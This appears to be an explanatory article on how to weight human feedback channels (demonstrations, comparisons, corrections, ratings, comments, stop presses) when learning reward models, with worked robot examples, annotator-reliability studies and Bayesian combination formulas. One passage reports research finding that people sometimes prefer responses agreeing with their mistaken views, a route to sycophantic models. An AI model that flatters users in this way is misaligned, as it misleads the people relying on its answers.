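# Weighting human feedback channels that differ in noise and reliability

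## What are feedback channels, and why weight them?

People can tell a learning system what they want by demonstrating the behaviour, picking the better of two attempts, fixing an attempt that went wrong, giving a score, writing a comment or pressing a stop button. Each of these is a feedback channel. Weighting the channels means deciding how far each one should move the system's estimate of what people want. The weights matter because the channels go wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

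Weighting feedback channels is a topic within reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as trial-and-error learning in which people's feedback replaces an objective that an engineer wrote in advance. Engineers have used it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots.

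### The quantity to estimate

Take a robot that delivers parcels across a town centre. Its owner wants the parcels to arrive quickly and also wants the robot to keep clear of pedestrians. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it, and a simple one for this robot would be:

score = −(minutes taken) − c × (close passes)

A close pass is any moment when the robot comes within arm's length of someone. The number c is the delay, in minutes, that the owner would accept to avoid one close pass. Suppose c is really 1.5. The owner has never written this down and probably could not state it, but their choices depend on it.

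A reward model is a network trained to estimate the reward function from feedback. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and training adjusts the policy until it scores well under the reward model. Errors in the reward model therefore lead to errors in the robot's behaviour. If the model estimates c at 1.2, the trained robot will skip a detour that adds 1.3 minutes and avoids one close pass, even though the owner would want the robot to take it.

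The examples use three routes. The market square takes 6 minutes with four close passes, the side street 7.5 minutes with one, and the ring path 10 minutes with none. Adding c = 1.5 for each close pass gives totals of 12, 9 and 10, so the owner likes the side street best and the square least.

### What each channel reveals

In a demonstration, the owner steers the robot down the side street by remote control. That one choice ranks the side street above every other route the owner could have taken. The side street is better than the square only if c is above 0.5, and better than the ring path only if c is below 2.5.

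In a comparison, the owner watches recordings of the square and the ring path and picks the ring path, which shows that c is above 1. No demonstration on this map could show this, because neither route is best and a careful owner would never drive either. All three possible comparisons together put c between 1 and 2.5, whereas repeating the demonstration any number of times only puts c between 0.5 and 2.5.

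Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal in a small simulated world in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They measured how much each channel's feedback narrowed the set of reward functions consistent with it. With five queries per channel, demonstrations narrowed the set most. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Stops narrowed it least in both cases. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) had found a similar pattern in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. When they let a program choose which channel to ask for next, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. However, Larian and colleagues assumed that all feedback was correct, so their ranking measures what each channel could reveal if people made no mistakes.

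People do make mistakes, and some channels also mislead in their own ways. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. An owner demonstrating a route with a laggy joystick will swing wide around every lamp post because of the lag, not by preference. It is also hard for a robot trained on demonstrations to outperform its demonstrator. Comparisons require less skill, and Kaufmann and colleagues judge them easier to give than ratings. But each answer carries little information, so a reward model can attribute the preference to the wrong feature. If the preferred recording of a path happened to be the sunny one, the model may learn to favour sunshine. A comparison also gives no information about whatever the two options share. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If two paths both reach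 the goal, choosing the one that avoids the rug shows that the person dislikes the rug route, but not whether reaching the goal matters to them.

A correction adjusts what the robot was already doing. If the owner pushes it half a metre away from a pram, the new path is presumably better than the original. The push is good evidence about how much clearance to give prams, but poor evidence about whether the robot should have been on that street.

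A rating is a score for one attempt, such as four out of five. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) treats ratings only as an ordering, so a four is better than a three, but the step from three to four need not equal the step from two to three. Raters' standards can also change over time. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how it did relative to their expectations, so a robot that has improved a lot may keep receiving a four.

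Written comments are the only channel that can state a reason. "Keep away from the school gate at three o'clock" gives a place and a time, and implies a concern. But comments can be hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", an instruction a robot could satisfy by never moving. To interpret it sensibly, the robot has to consider what else the person might have said, since someone who wanted it to stay still would have told it to.

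The stop button gives the least information of the six channels. It shows that the person preferred stopping the robot to whatever was about to happen but, as Baur and colleagues note, not what the robot should have done instead. Kaufmann and colleagues class stops as a supplement, too sparse to train a reward model alone. A stop can still be the most urgent of the six signals, and how much a channel reveals on average is a poor guide to how much a particular signal matters.

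### Noise, bias and limited coverage

Three separate defects explain these examples. Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next. The owner misses a close pass in one recording and imagines one in another, but over many recordings these errors average out. Bias is error in a consistent direction. Customers who rate the robot see when the parcel arrived but not the pedestrians it brushed past, so their ratings understate c, and another thousand ratings from the same customers will understate it just as much. Limited coverage means that the feedback gives no information about some part of the question. If the town centre has no stairs, no amount of feedback gathered there will show how the owner wants the robot to behave on stairs. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous, and the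 remedy is to gather feedback in a different environment.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes much the same distinctions, under the names precision, unbiasedness and informativeness, and explains how to check for each. Noise is easier to check than bias, because a designer can ask the same person the same question twice and see how often the answer changes. Checking for bias requires an outside reference, such as a set of cases with known answers, and there is none when human feedback is the only source of information about the goal. Without one, a channel with little noise and a large bias can't be told apart from a reliable channel, because both give consistent answers.

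Bias and coverage problems can also arise together, from who chooses to respond. Thumbs-up buttons in chatbots mostly collect feedback from people who are very pleased or very annoyed. The resulting error is hard to measure without a benchmark. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from address lists, was off by 4 points. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people, partly because the survey under-represented adults without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated,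 and did not correct for it.

### Combining two channels

The standard way to combine two unbiased measurements is to weight each by one over its variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely the estimate would scatter if one collected the data again. No other weighted average of independent measurements has a smaller variance. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe this weighting as the basic method for pooling medical studies that all estimate the same quantity.

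The rule also works for different kinds of human labels. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses it to estimate an AI model's accuracy from ordinary labels, which give the right answer to a question, and complementary labels, which only rule out a wrong one. Both kinds give unbiased estimates, but those from complementary labels are noisier. For a model that gets 70% of four-option questions right, the formulas imply that one ordinary label is worth nearly four complementary ones.

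Suppose the robot's designer has two channels that both estimate c and, for simplicity, that every judgement is a direct guess at c in minutes. Channel A holds 100 judgements from people who watched whole deliveries. These judgements are unbiased and have a standard deviation of 1, so the variance of their average is 1/100, or 0.01. Channel B holds 10,000 judgements from customers, with a standard deviation of 2, so the variance of their average is 4/10,000, or 0.0004. But the customers never see the pedestrians, and their average comes out 0.3 too low.

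Weighting by noise alone gives B a share of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0004), which is 96%. The combined estimate therefore has 96% of B's bias, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.29. Channel A alone would give a typical error of 0.10, so adding B's 10,000 judgements nearly triples the error.

The repair is to count the bias as part of B's unreliability. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the weight that minimises the average squared error, and for two independent channels it comes to:

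weight on B = variance of A / (variance of A + variance of B + bias²)

With the robot's numbers this is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0004 + 0.09), or about 10%.

| How the designer combines the channels | Weight on B | Typical error in c (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel A only | 0% | 0.100 |
| Channel B only | 100% | 0.301 |
| Weights from noise alone | 96% | 0.289 |
| Weights from noise and squared bias | 10% | 0.095 |

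The gain in the last row is small. Channel A alone would reach the same error of 0.095 with 111 judgements instead of 100, so the 10,000 customers add about as much as eleven more careful observers. With a million customers, the best possible error is still 0.095, while the error from weighting by noise alone rises slightly, to 0.30, because the larger sample pushes B's weight towards 100%. The noise-only rule would beat channel A only if B's bias were under about 0.10 minutes, or six seconds. Oberst and colleagues make the general point that the error of this rule has no upper limit as the bias grows.

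All of this assumes that the designer knows the size of the bias. If the designer also knows its direction, correcting the bias works better than down-weighting the channel for it. Adding 0.3 back to channel B and then weighting by noise reduces the error to 0.02. More usually, the designer suspects a bias but has not measured it. Oberst and colleagues show that estimating the bias from the gap between the two channels is at least as hard as the original problem, because the gap contains the noise of both channels. They also cite an old statistical result that no method of combining the two can beat the unbiased channel at every possible level of bias. In their simulations, the results were worst at intermediate levels of bias, which were large enough to do harm but too small to detect with confidence.

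The robot example falls in that region. If the designer estimates the bias from the gap and puts the result into the formula above, the typical error is about 0.11 (assuming normally distributed errors), which is slightly worse than discarding the customers' judgements. To make channel B useful, the designer would need outside information about its bias, from deliveries where the owner's true preference is already on record.

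Medicine has longer experience with this problem. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked experts to judge the likely biases of eight studies of a treatment in antenatal care, only one of them a randomised trial, and then pooled the studies. Adjusting for those biases mainly made the combined estimate less certain, moving it by about 10% but almost tripling its variance.

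### Three approaches to the weights

Real channels are harder to combine than A and B because they don't measure the same quantity on the same scale. A comparison gives a choice, a stop gives a moment in time, and a comment gives a sentence. A single weight per channel may also be too crude when the channels cover different things. For example, customers can reliably say whether a parcel arrived crushed, but they are a poor source of information about pedestrians.

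One approach is to build an explicit probability model of each channel. The designer specifies how likely a person is to give a particular piece of feedback if a given reward function is the true one, including a number for how reliably people pick the better option. Combining the channels by the rules of probability then determines their weights. Jeon and colleagues set out the general scheme, and Baur and colleagues built a version that trains neural networks.

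Another approach is to learn each channel's reliability from data, either by testing it on tasks with known answers or by measuring how well different sources agree.

The third is to set the weights by hand. The designer trains one reward model on several channels at once and multiplies each channel's errors by a chosen number before adding them up. Baur and colleagues describe this as the usual practice when a system learns from more than one channel. Villner and Bottai report that medical reviewers have used a similar scheme, giving randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2 based on study design alone.

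The approaches overlap because a probability model still needs a reliability figure for each channel, which someone has to measure or guess.

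## How much do the channels differ in noise and bias?

Researchers have measured reliability most fully for comparisons and ratings. They ask one annotator the same question twice, and they ask several annotators the same question to see how much they agree. Disagreement between annotators can come from real differences in taste as well as from noise. When an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer, that is better evidence of noise, although annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

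### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. Participants chose between two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

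Suppose each person has a usual answer to every pair and gives it with a fixed probability. Repeat agreement of 68% then implies a probability of 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This treats every change of mind as a switch to the other answer, though participants could also call a tie. The same calculation gives about 85% for the clear preferences and 71% for the slight ones. With only 46 and 29 pairs in the two groups, the difference could be chance, but it is in the expected direction. If it is real, a single reliability figure for comparisons is too high for close calls and too low for easy ones.

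Experts judging paintings were more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed each expert 30 pairs a second time and found that experts agreed with their own earlier choices between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the expert. But as few as ten other pairs separated a repeat from the original, so memory may have raised the agreement.

For ratings, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to score the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5, then again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases (67%) and never changed it by more than one point. The 67% is not equivalent to the 68% for comparisons, because someone guessing at random would repeat a five-point score about a fifth of the time and a two-way choice half the time.

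### Asking different people

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project collected both ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot responses, and found a negligible difference in how well annotators agreed. It measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements more heavily. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports an initial kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.489 for comparisons graded by strength.

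The published datasets look much better than this because the researchers filtered them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar of five judgements on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. Keeping the closest three judgements would raise agreement even if everyone had guessed, so the filtered figure doesn't measure how reliable a single annotator is. Filtering also reduces differences between tasks. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), kappa after filtering is between 0.89 and 0.90 for general, science and coding questions.

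Without such filtering, the task seems to matter more than the channel. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Annotators can also agree well on comparisons when there is a right answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs of reasoning paths and gave identical labels on 70, for a kappa of 0.71. Professional translators choosing the better of two translations of similar quality reached only about 0.24 on a comparable scale.

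### Are comparisons more reliable than ratings?

Many researchers say that comparisons are less noisy than ratings. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) gives the usual reason, which is that a rater has to hold a consistent standard from one item to the next, whereas someone choosing between two items does not. Two experts who compared dialogues for that paper agreed with a kappa of 0.83. However, the ratings used for contrast came from ordinary users, so expertise could account for the difference.

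Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer test. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five criteria. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria. Each expert's ratings can be converted into implied choices, so the two channels can be compared on the same pairs. All five experts in a genre agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing and 29% when rating. Comparison's advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, the two vaguest criteria, and smallest for coloration. The experts were more familiar with the paintings by the time they compared them, which may explain some of the advantage.

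*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found more agreement on comparisons among eight people judging image captions, but each task had only ten questions.

The result is weaker for translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professionals judge the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, or just choosing the better of two. Choosing the better translation barely improved agreement over marking errors one translation at a time. Marking errors side by side raised agreement from 0.235 to 0.359 for English to German and from 0.218 to 0.251 for Chinese to English. When both translations contained the same error, side-by-side marking also raised the rate at which professionals marked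 it identically in each, from 24% to 67% for Chinese to English.

| Task | Agreement measure | Judged singly or rated | Compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese paintings | Fleiss' kappa, same pairs | 0.306 | 0.373 |
| Chatbot responses | Weighted Cohen's kappa, before filtering | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| Chinese–English translation | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.218 | 0.238 |
| English–German translation | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.235 | 0.240 |

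All three measures run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, but they are calculated differently, so only figures within the same row are comparable. The figures in the chatbot row come from two publications, though, and may not have been measured at exactly the same stage.

The HelpSteer2 annotators saw both responses when they rated them, which may be why comparing added so little. Much of the advantage of choosing over scoring may come from seeing the alternative, so these results don't show that choosing is inherently more consistent. The advantage is best supported for matters of taste where the alternative is scoring items one by one on a loosely defined scale. It has little support where the criteria are clear or where raters already see both options.

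Comparisons also took more time in the painting study, at 108 expert-hours against about 7 for ratings. One expert's comparisons took roughly seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half combined and correlated at 0.910 with their panel's ranking. The benchmark differs between the two channels, so the correlations are only roughly comparable, but a designer with a fixed budget might well do better to hire more raters.

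### Rating and ranking the same responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that ratings and comparisons disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs of chatbot responses, though they should usually agree if both are noisy measures of one preference. Thirteen crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 7, and another thirteen chose between the responses in each pair or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that a 5 and a 4 counted as a preference for the first response.

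The ratings and rankings favoured opposite responses on only 14% of pairs. On another 45%, one channel had a winner and the other had a tie, so the headline figure overstates the conflict.

Ordinary disagreement between people may account for most of the rest. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's rankings with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and rankings. But those ratings and rankings each pool three people's answers, which should reduce noise and raise agreement, so the format probably still has some effect. In one case they describe, the people ranking preferred a response for its dense detail, while the people rating it marked it down for the same detail.

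The evaluation format affected how the trained systems compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the rankings-based system beat a reference model 45% of the time, and the ratings-based system beat it 39% of the time. When people judged by rating, the two systems did almost equally well.

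Later studies used the same people for both channels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated two responses and then compared them, and the strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness scores. Of the pairs with equal scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner, which suggests that a five-point scale is often too coarse to register a small preference. But annotators who have just written down two scores are likely to stand by them, so 0.90 probably overstates how well the channels agree. Song and colleagues' translators worked in separate sessions, and their error marks on single translations ordered a pair the same way as their direct choices only 55% of the time, ties included. Some of that disagreement comes from ties, which were more than twice as common in direct choices. Some is noise, since people in the three-day repeat test changed their answers about a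 third of the time even with the format unchanged.

### Consistent errors

The best-measured bias in ratings is that raters use the scale differently. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert reference paintings from their own genre to illustrate the scores, but the experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Extreme scores (1 or 5) made up 10% of one expert's ratings and 81% of another's. If a reward model is trained on such scores pooled together, it will treat differences between raters as differences in quality.

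A plain comparison avoids this problem, but it returns when annotators also rate how much better the winner is. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better" for one of the two responses, while ratings from a second vendor clustered around no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the second group had easier prompts. The order of the responses can also affect comparisons. HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

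Bansal and colleagues found no sign that people favour longer answers, though other researchers often say so. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. But all the responses were short, and Bansal and colleagues warn against concluding that people have no such preference in general. The evidence for two other biases is better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written response that agrees with their mistaken view to a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that assertive wording makes annotators notice fewer factual errors. Both biases could affect ratings as easily as comparisons, so agreement between the two channels would not rule them out.

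People who correct a draft tend to stay close to it. Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) found that edited machine translations were simpler and kept more traces of the source language than translations written from scratch. If the same happens when annotators correct a chatbot's answer, the text they leave unchanged is weak evidence that they approve of it.

Demonstrations need another kind of test, because two people can drive different routes and both drive well. Researchers usually train policies on the demonstrations and measure how well the policies perform. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues tested robot arm demonstrations this way in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), known as the robomimic study. For most tasks they had 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator and 300 from six operators of mixed skill. On the harder tasks, policies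 trained on the larger mixed set generally did worse. Such a result shows how useful a whole set is, but does not separate the effect of clumsiness from that of differences in style.

None of these experiments tested all six channels (ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, comments and stops) with the same people and tasks. Zhao and colleagues' matched design covers only two of them. A designer who ranks all six by reliability is therefore combining figures from different people doing different tasks.

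### Preferences that may not exist

All these measurements assume that people have a settled preference and that their answers vary around it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often have none. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart. Some had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Others formed a view on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, so a different wording produced a different view.

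Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases where one annotator had scored nearly identical material twice. In 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they tested pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one phrasing and 0 in another.

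They also classified 44 inconsistent repeats from PRISM and judged that 57% reflected no preference at all and 32% a preference formed on the spot. These percentages apply only to answers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't measure how common such answers are overall. Choosing between the two categories also requires a judgement about content, since a greeting gives people little to have a view on, while a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model gives them too many things to consider.

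The most worrying finding from Ghafouri and colleagues is that less consistent annotators tend to give lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that this is not symmetric noise. The rating scale could also explain the pattern, since anyone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

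Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. Another objection is that a noise model with separate reliability figures for each annotator and question could account for all these inconsistencies. They accept that such models are often appropriate. For example, someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a system can reasonably learn from it. But they argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. An answer with no opinion behind it should get no weight, while one that depends on the wording may be informative as long as the wording stays fixed.

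*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that an annotator's state and what they have recently seen may shift their answers. It suggests auditing this hypothesis, but notes that preference datasets rarely record the information needed to do so.

A channel's "true" noise level is hard to define when wording largely determines the answer, because the average score then depends on which wordings the designer happened to use. The annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 averaged 53, and a thousand more scores would make that average very precise without making it a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues say people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and a noise level is meaningful in those cases. For contested or trivial questions, a reliability figure describes one channel used with one wording and one group of annotators, and it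 may not hold if any of those changes.

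## How does a probability model combine the channels?

With a probability model of each channel, a designer can infer the reward function from the feedback. The calculation raises the probability of candidate reward functions that make the observed feedback likely and lowers the probability of the rest. It takes the same form for a press of the stop button as for a ten-minute demonstration, so both can contribute to one estimate.

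### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues call their version of this method reward-rational choice. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assume that people are more likely to pick the better ones. In a comparison, the options are the two recordings. In a demonstration, they are all the routes the owner could have driven. With the stop button, they are pressing it and leaving it alone. A button press has no reward of its own, so the designer also has to specify what behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues take a press to mean that the robot stays where it is from then on, and no press to mean that it carries on as planned.

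The probability of each choice is then:

probability of an option = exp(β × its reward) / (sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options)

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, mistakes become rarer and smaller. In the parcel robot's town, with c at its true value of 1.5, the side street has a reward of −9, the ring path −10 and the market square −12. The owner's chances of demonstrating each route depend on β as follows:

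| β | Side street | Ring path | Market square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | under 0.1% |

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming only that a person's choices come, on average, within some fixed distance of the best available reward. Of all the formulas consistent with that assumption, the exponential adds the fewest others. β is lower for people whose choices fall further short of the best reward. For choices between two options, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives another derivation, in which people perceive the quality of each option with a random error that follows a particular distribution. Both derivations treat mistakes as random, and the formula has no term for bias.

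The designer also has to get the set of options right, and for most channels nobody writes it down. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong set can lead to worse estimates. Suppose the owner rarely makes mistakes but doesn't know that the side street exists, and so drives the ring path. Choosing the ring path over the square implies only that c is above 1. A robot that assumes the owner considered all three routes would conclude that c is above 2.5, and would then accept delays of two and a half minutes to avoid a single close pass.

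### A formula for each channel

For comparisons, the general formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

With β at 1, the owner picks the ring path over the square 88% of the time, because the two differ by two units of reward. The side street and the ring path differ by only one unit, and the owner gets that comparison right 73% of the time. A single β therefore already allows for more mistakes when the options are closer in reward. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is consistent with this. One β would produce its reliability figures for both clear and slight preferences if the reward gaps were roughly twice as large for the clear ones.

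Reward models for chatbots usually omit β, as does the standard training formula in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*. This is harmless when comparisons are the only channel, because halving β and doubling every reward gives the same probabilities. But with a second channel, the ratio between the two channels' coefficients matters, and omitting both treats them as equal.

Demonstrations have too many alternatives to list. A robot with four possible moves at each step has over a million ten-step paths. Baur and colleagues, like Larian and colleagues, therefore score a demonstration one step at a time. At each step, the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward still obtainable if the person takes that action and makes no mistakes afterwards. Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the likelihood of the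 demonstration.

For ratings, Baur and colleagues use the ordered logit model, a standard tool for analysing answers on a scale. It supposes that a rater forms a noisy impression of a trajectory's reward and reports which of several bands the impression falls into. The boundaries between the bands are called cutpoints, and they need not be evenly spaced:

probability of rating k = F(upper cutpoint of k − reward) − F(lower cutpoint of k − reward)

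Here F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose a rating of four covers impressions between −9.5 and −8. The side street, with a reward of −9, gets a four with probability F(1) − F(−0.5), which is 35%. The square, at −12, gets a four only 6% of the time. A four is therefore evidence for reward functions that put the delivery's reward in or near that band.

Simple praise and punishment depend on what people expected, so Jeon and colleagues propose a different model for them. In this model, someone who punishes the robot is choosing the trajectory they had expected over the one they saw.

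There are also two models of the stop button. The one from Jeon and colleagues compares two futures, staying put and carrying on. Baur and colleagues look back instead. At each step they calculate a shortfall, which is the reward the robot gave up by not taking the best available action. The shortfalls accumulate, and the chance of a stop grows with the total:

probability of stopping now = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

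λ sets how unforgiving the supervisor is, and ρ reduces the weight of older mistakes. The likelihood of a stop at step 20 is the chance of no stop in the first 19 steps multiplied by the chance of a stop at step 20 given no earlier stop. A run without a stop is also evidence, because it suggests the robot did little wrong.

Suppose the robot turns into the market square instead of the side street, which gives up three units of reward at once, and makes no further mistakes. With λ at 0.1, the chance of a stop at that step is 26%. If the shortfall never fades, the chance stays at 26% at every later step. In their simulations, Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1, which removes nine-tenths of the accumulated shortfall at each step, so the chance would fall to 3% at the next step and 0.3% at the one after. The choice of model also affects what the robot learns. If the owner presses stop just after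 the robot has brushed past a pram, the stop is evidence against what the robot has just done under the backward-looking model, and against what it was about to do next under the forward-looking one.

Corrections and comments fit the same scheme, though it is harder to say what else the person might have done or written.

### Adding up the evidence

If the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed, the probability of receiving all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. Jeon and colleagues and Baur and colleagues both combine channels in this way:

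posterior probability of a reward function ∝ prior probability × likelihood of piece 1 × likelihood of piece 2 × …

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior probability is what the designer believed before seeing any feedback. Each piece of feedback can have its own β.

A small example shows how β acts as a weight. Suppose the robot's designer considers only two reward functions and thinks them equally likely. Under "safe", the careful option in any two-way choice is worth one unit more than the quick one. Under "fast", it is worth one unit less. A person then picks the careful option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β)) if "safe" is true and 1/(1 + exp(β)) if "fast" is true. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β), so a careful choice multiplies the odds on "safe" by exp(β). The log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds, start at zero because the two reward functions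 are equally likely. Each careful choice adds β to the log-odds of "safe", and each quick choice subtracts β.

Now suppose that three comparisons favour "safe" and one demonstration favours "fast". Treat the demonstration as a single two-way choice for the moment, and give every comparison a β of 1. The result depends on the β of the demonstration:

| β of the demonstration | Implied chance that the demonstrator chooses correctly | Log-odds of "safe" | Probability of "safe" |
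| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 73% | 3 − 1 = 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 3 − 3 = 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 3 − 4 = −1 | 27% |

The feedback is the same in every row, so the designer's assumption about the demonstrator's reliability is enough to change the model's conclusion from a confident "safe" to a probable "fast".

The second column uses an older result about voting, which Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 and Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The result applies to independent sources that answer a yes-or-no question, each with a known probability p of being right. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the rule that makes the fewest errors is a vote in which each source has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). In the robot example, that weight equals β.

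The formula gives no weight to a source that is right half the time, and it treats the answers of a source that is usually wrong as evidence for the opposite. The weight climbs steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, from 2.9 at 95% accuracy to 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Mistaking a 95% source for a 99% source therefore raises its weight by more than half. Someone who got five out of five test questions right would have infinite weight if the designer treated that score as their true accuracy. For samples that small, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme weight, the measured accuracy minus one half.

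They also derive a measure of how accurate a group of voters is likely to be. By that measure, one source that is right 90% of the time contributes about as much as 22 sources that are right 60% of the time. The stronger source has only about five times the weight of a weaker one, but most of the weaker sources' votes cancel each other out.

When the candidate reward functions agree on which option is better and differ only on how much better it is, the coefficient β affects the estimate of the reward as well as the weight given to the feedback. Error-free comparisons of the robot's three routes could only place c between 1 and 2.5, but the frequency of the owner's mistakes narrows that range. The ring path beats the square by 4c − 4 units, so an owner with a β of 1 and a c of 1.5 picks it 88% of the time. A designer who knows β and observes that rate over many repeats can infer that c is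 1.5. One who wrongly believes that β is 2 will infer 1.25 from the same answers, and one who believes it is 0.5 will infer 2. Collecting more comparisons of these two routes would not correct either estimate, because the bias comes from the wrong β.

### When errors are linked

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the errors in each piece of feedback are independent. Berend and Kontorovich describe independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind their voting rule, since the prior odds are easy to estimate from data.

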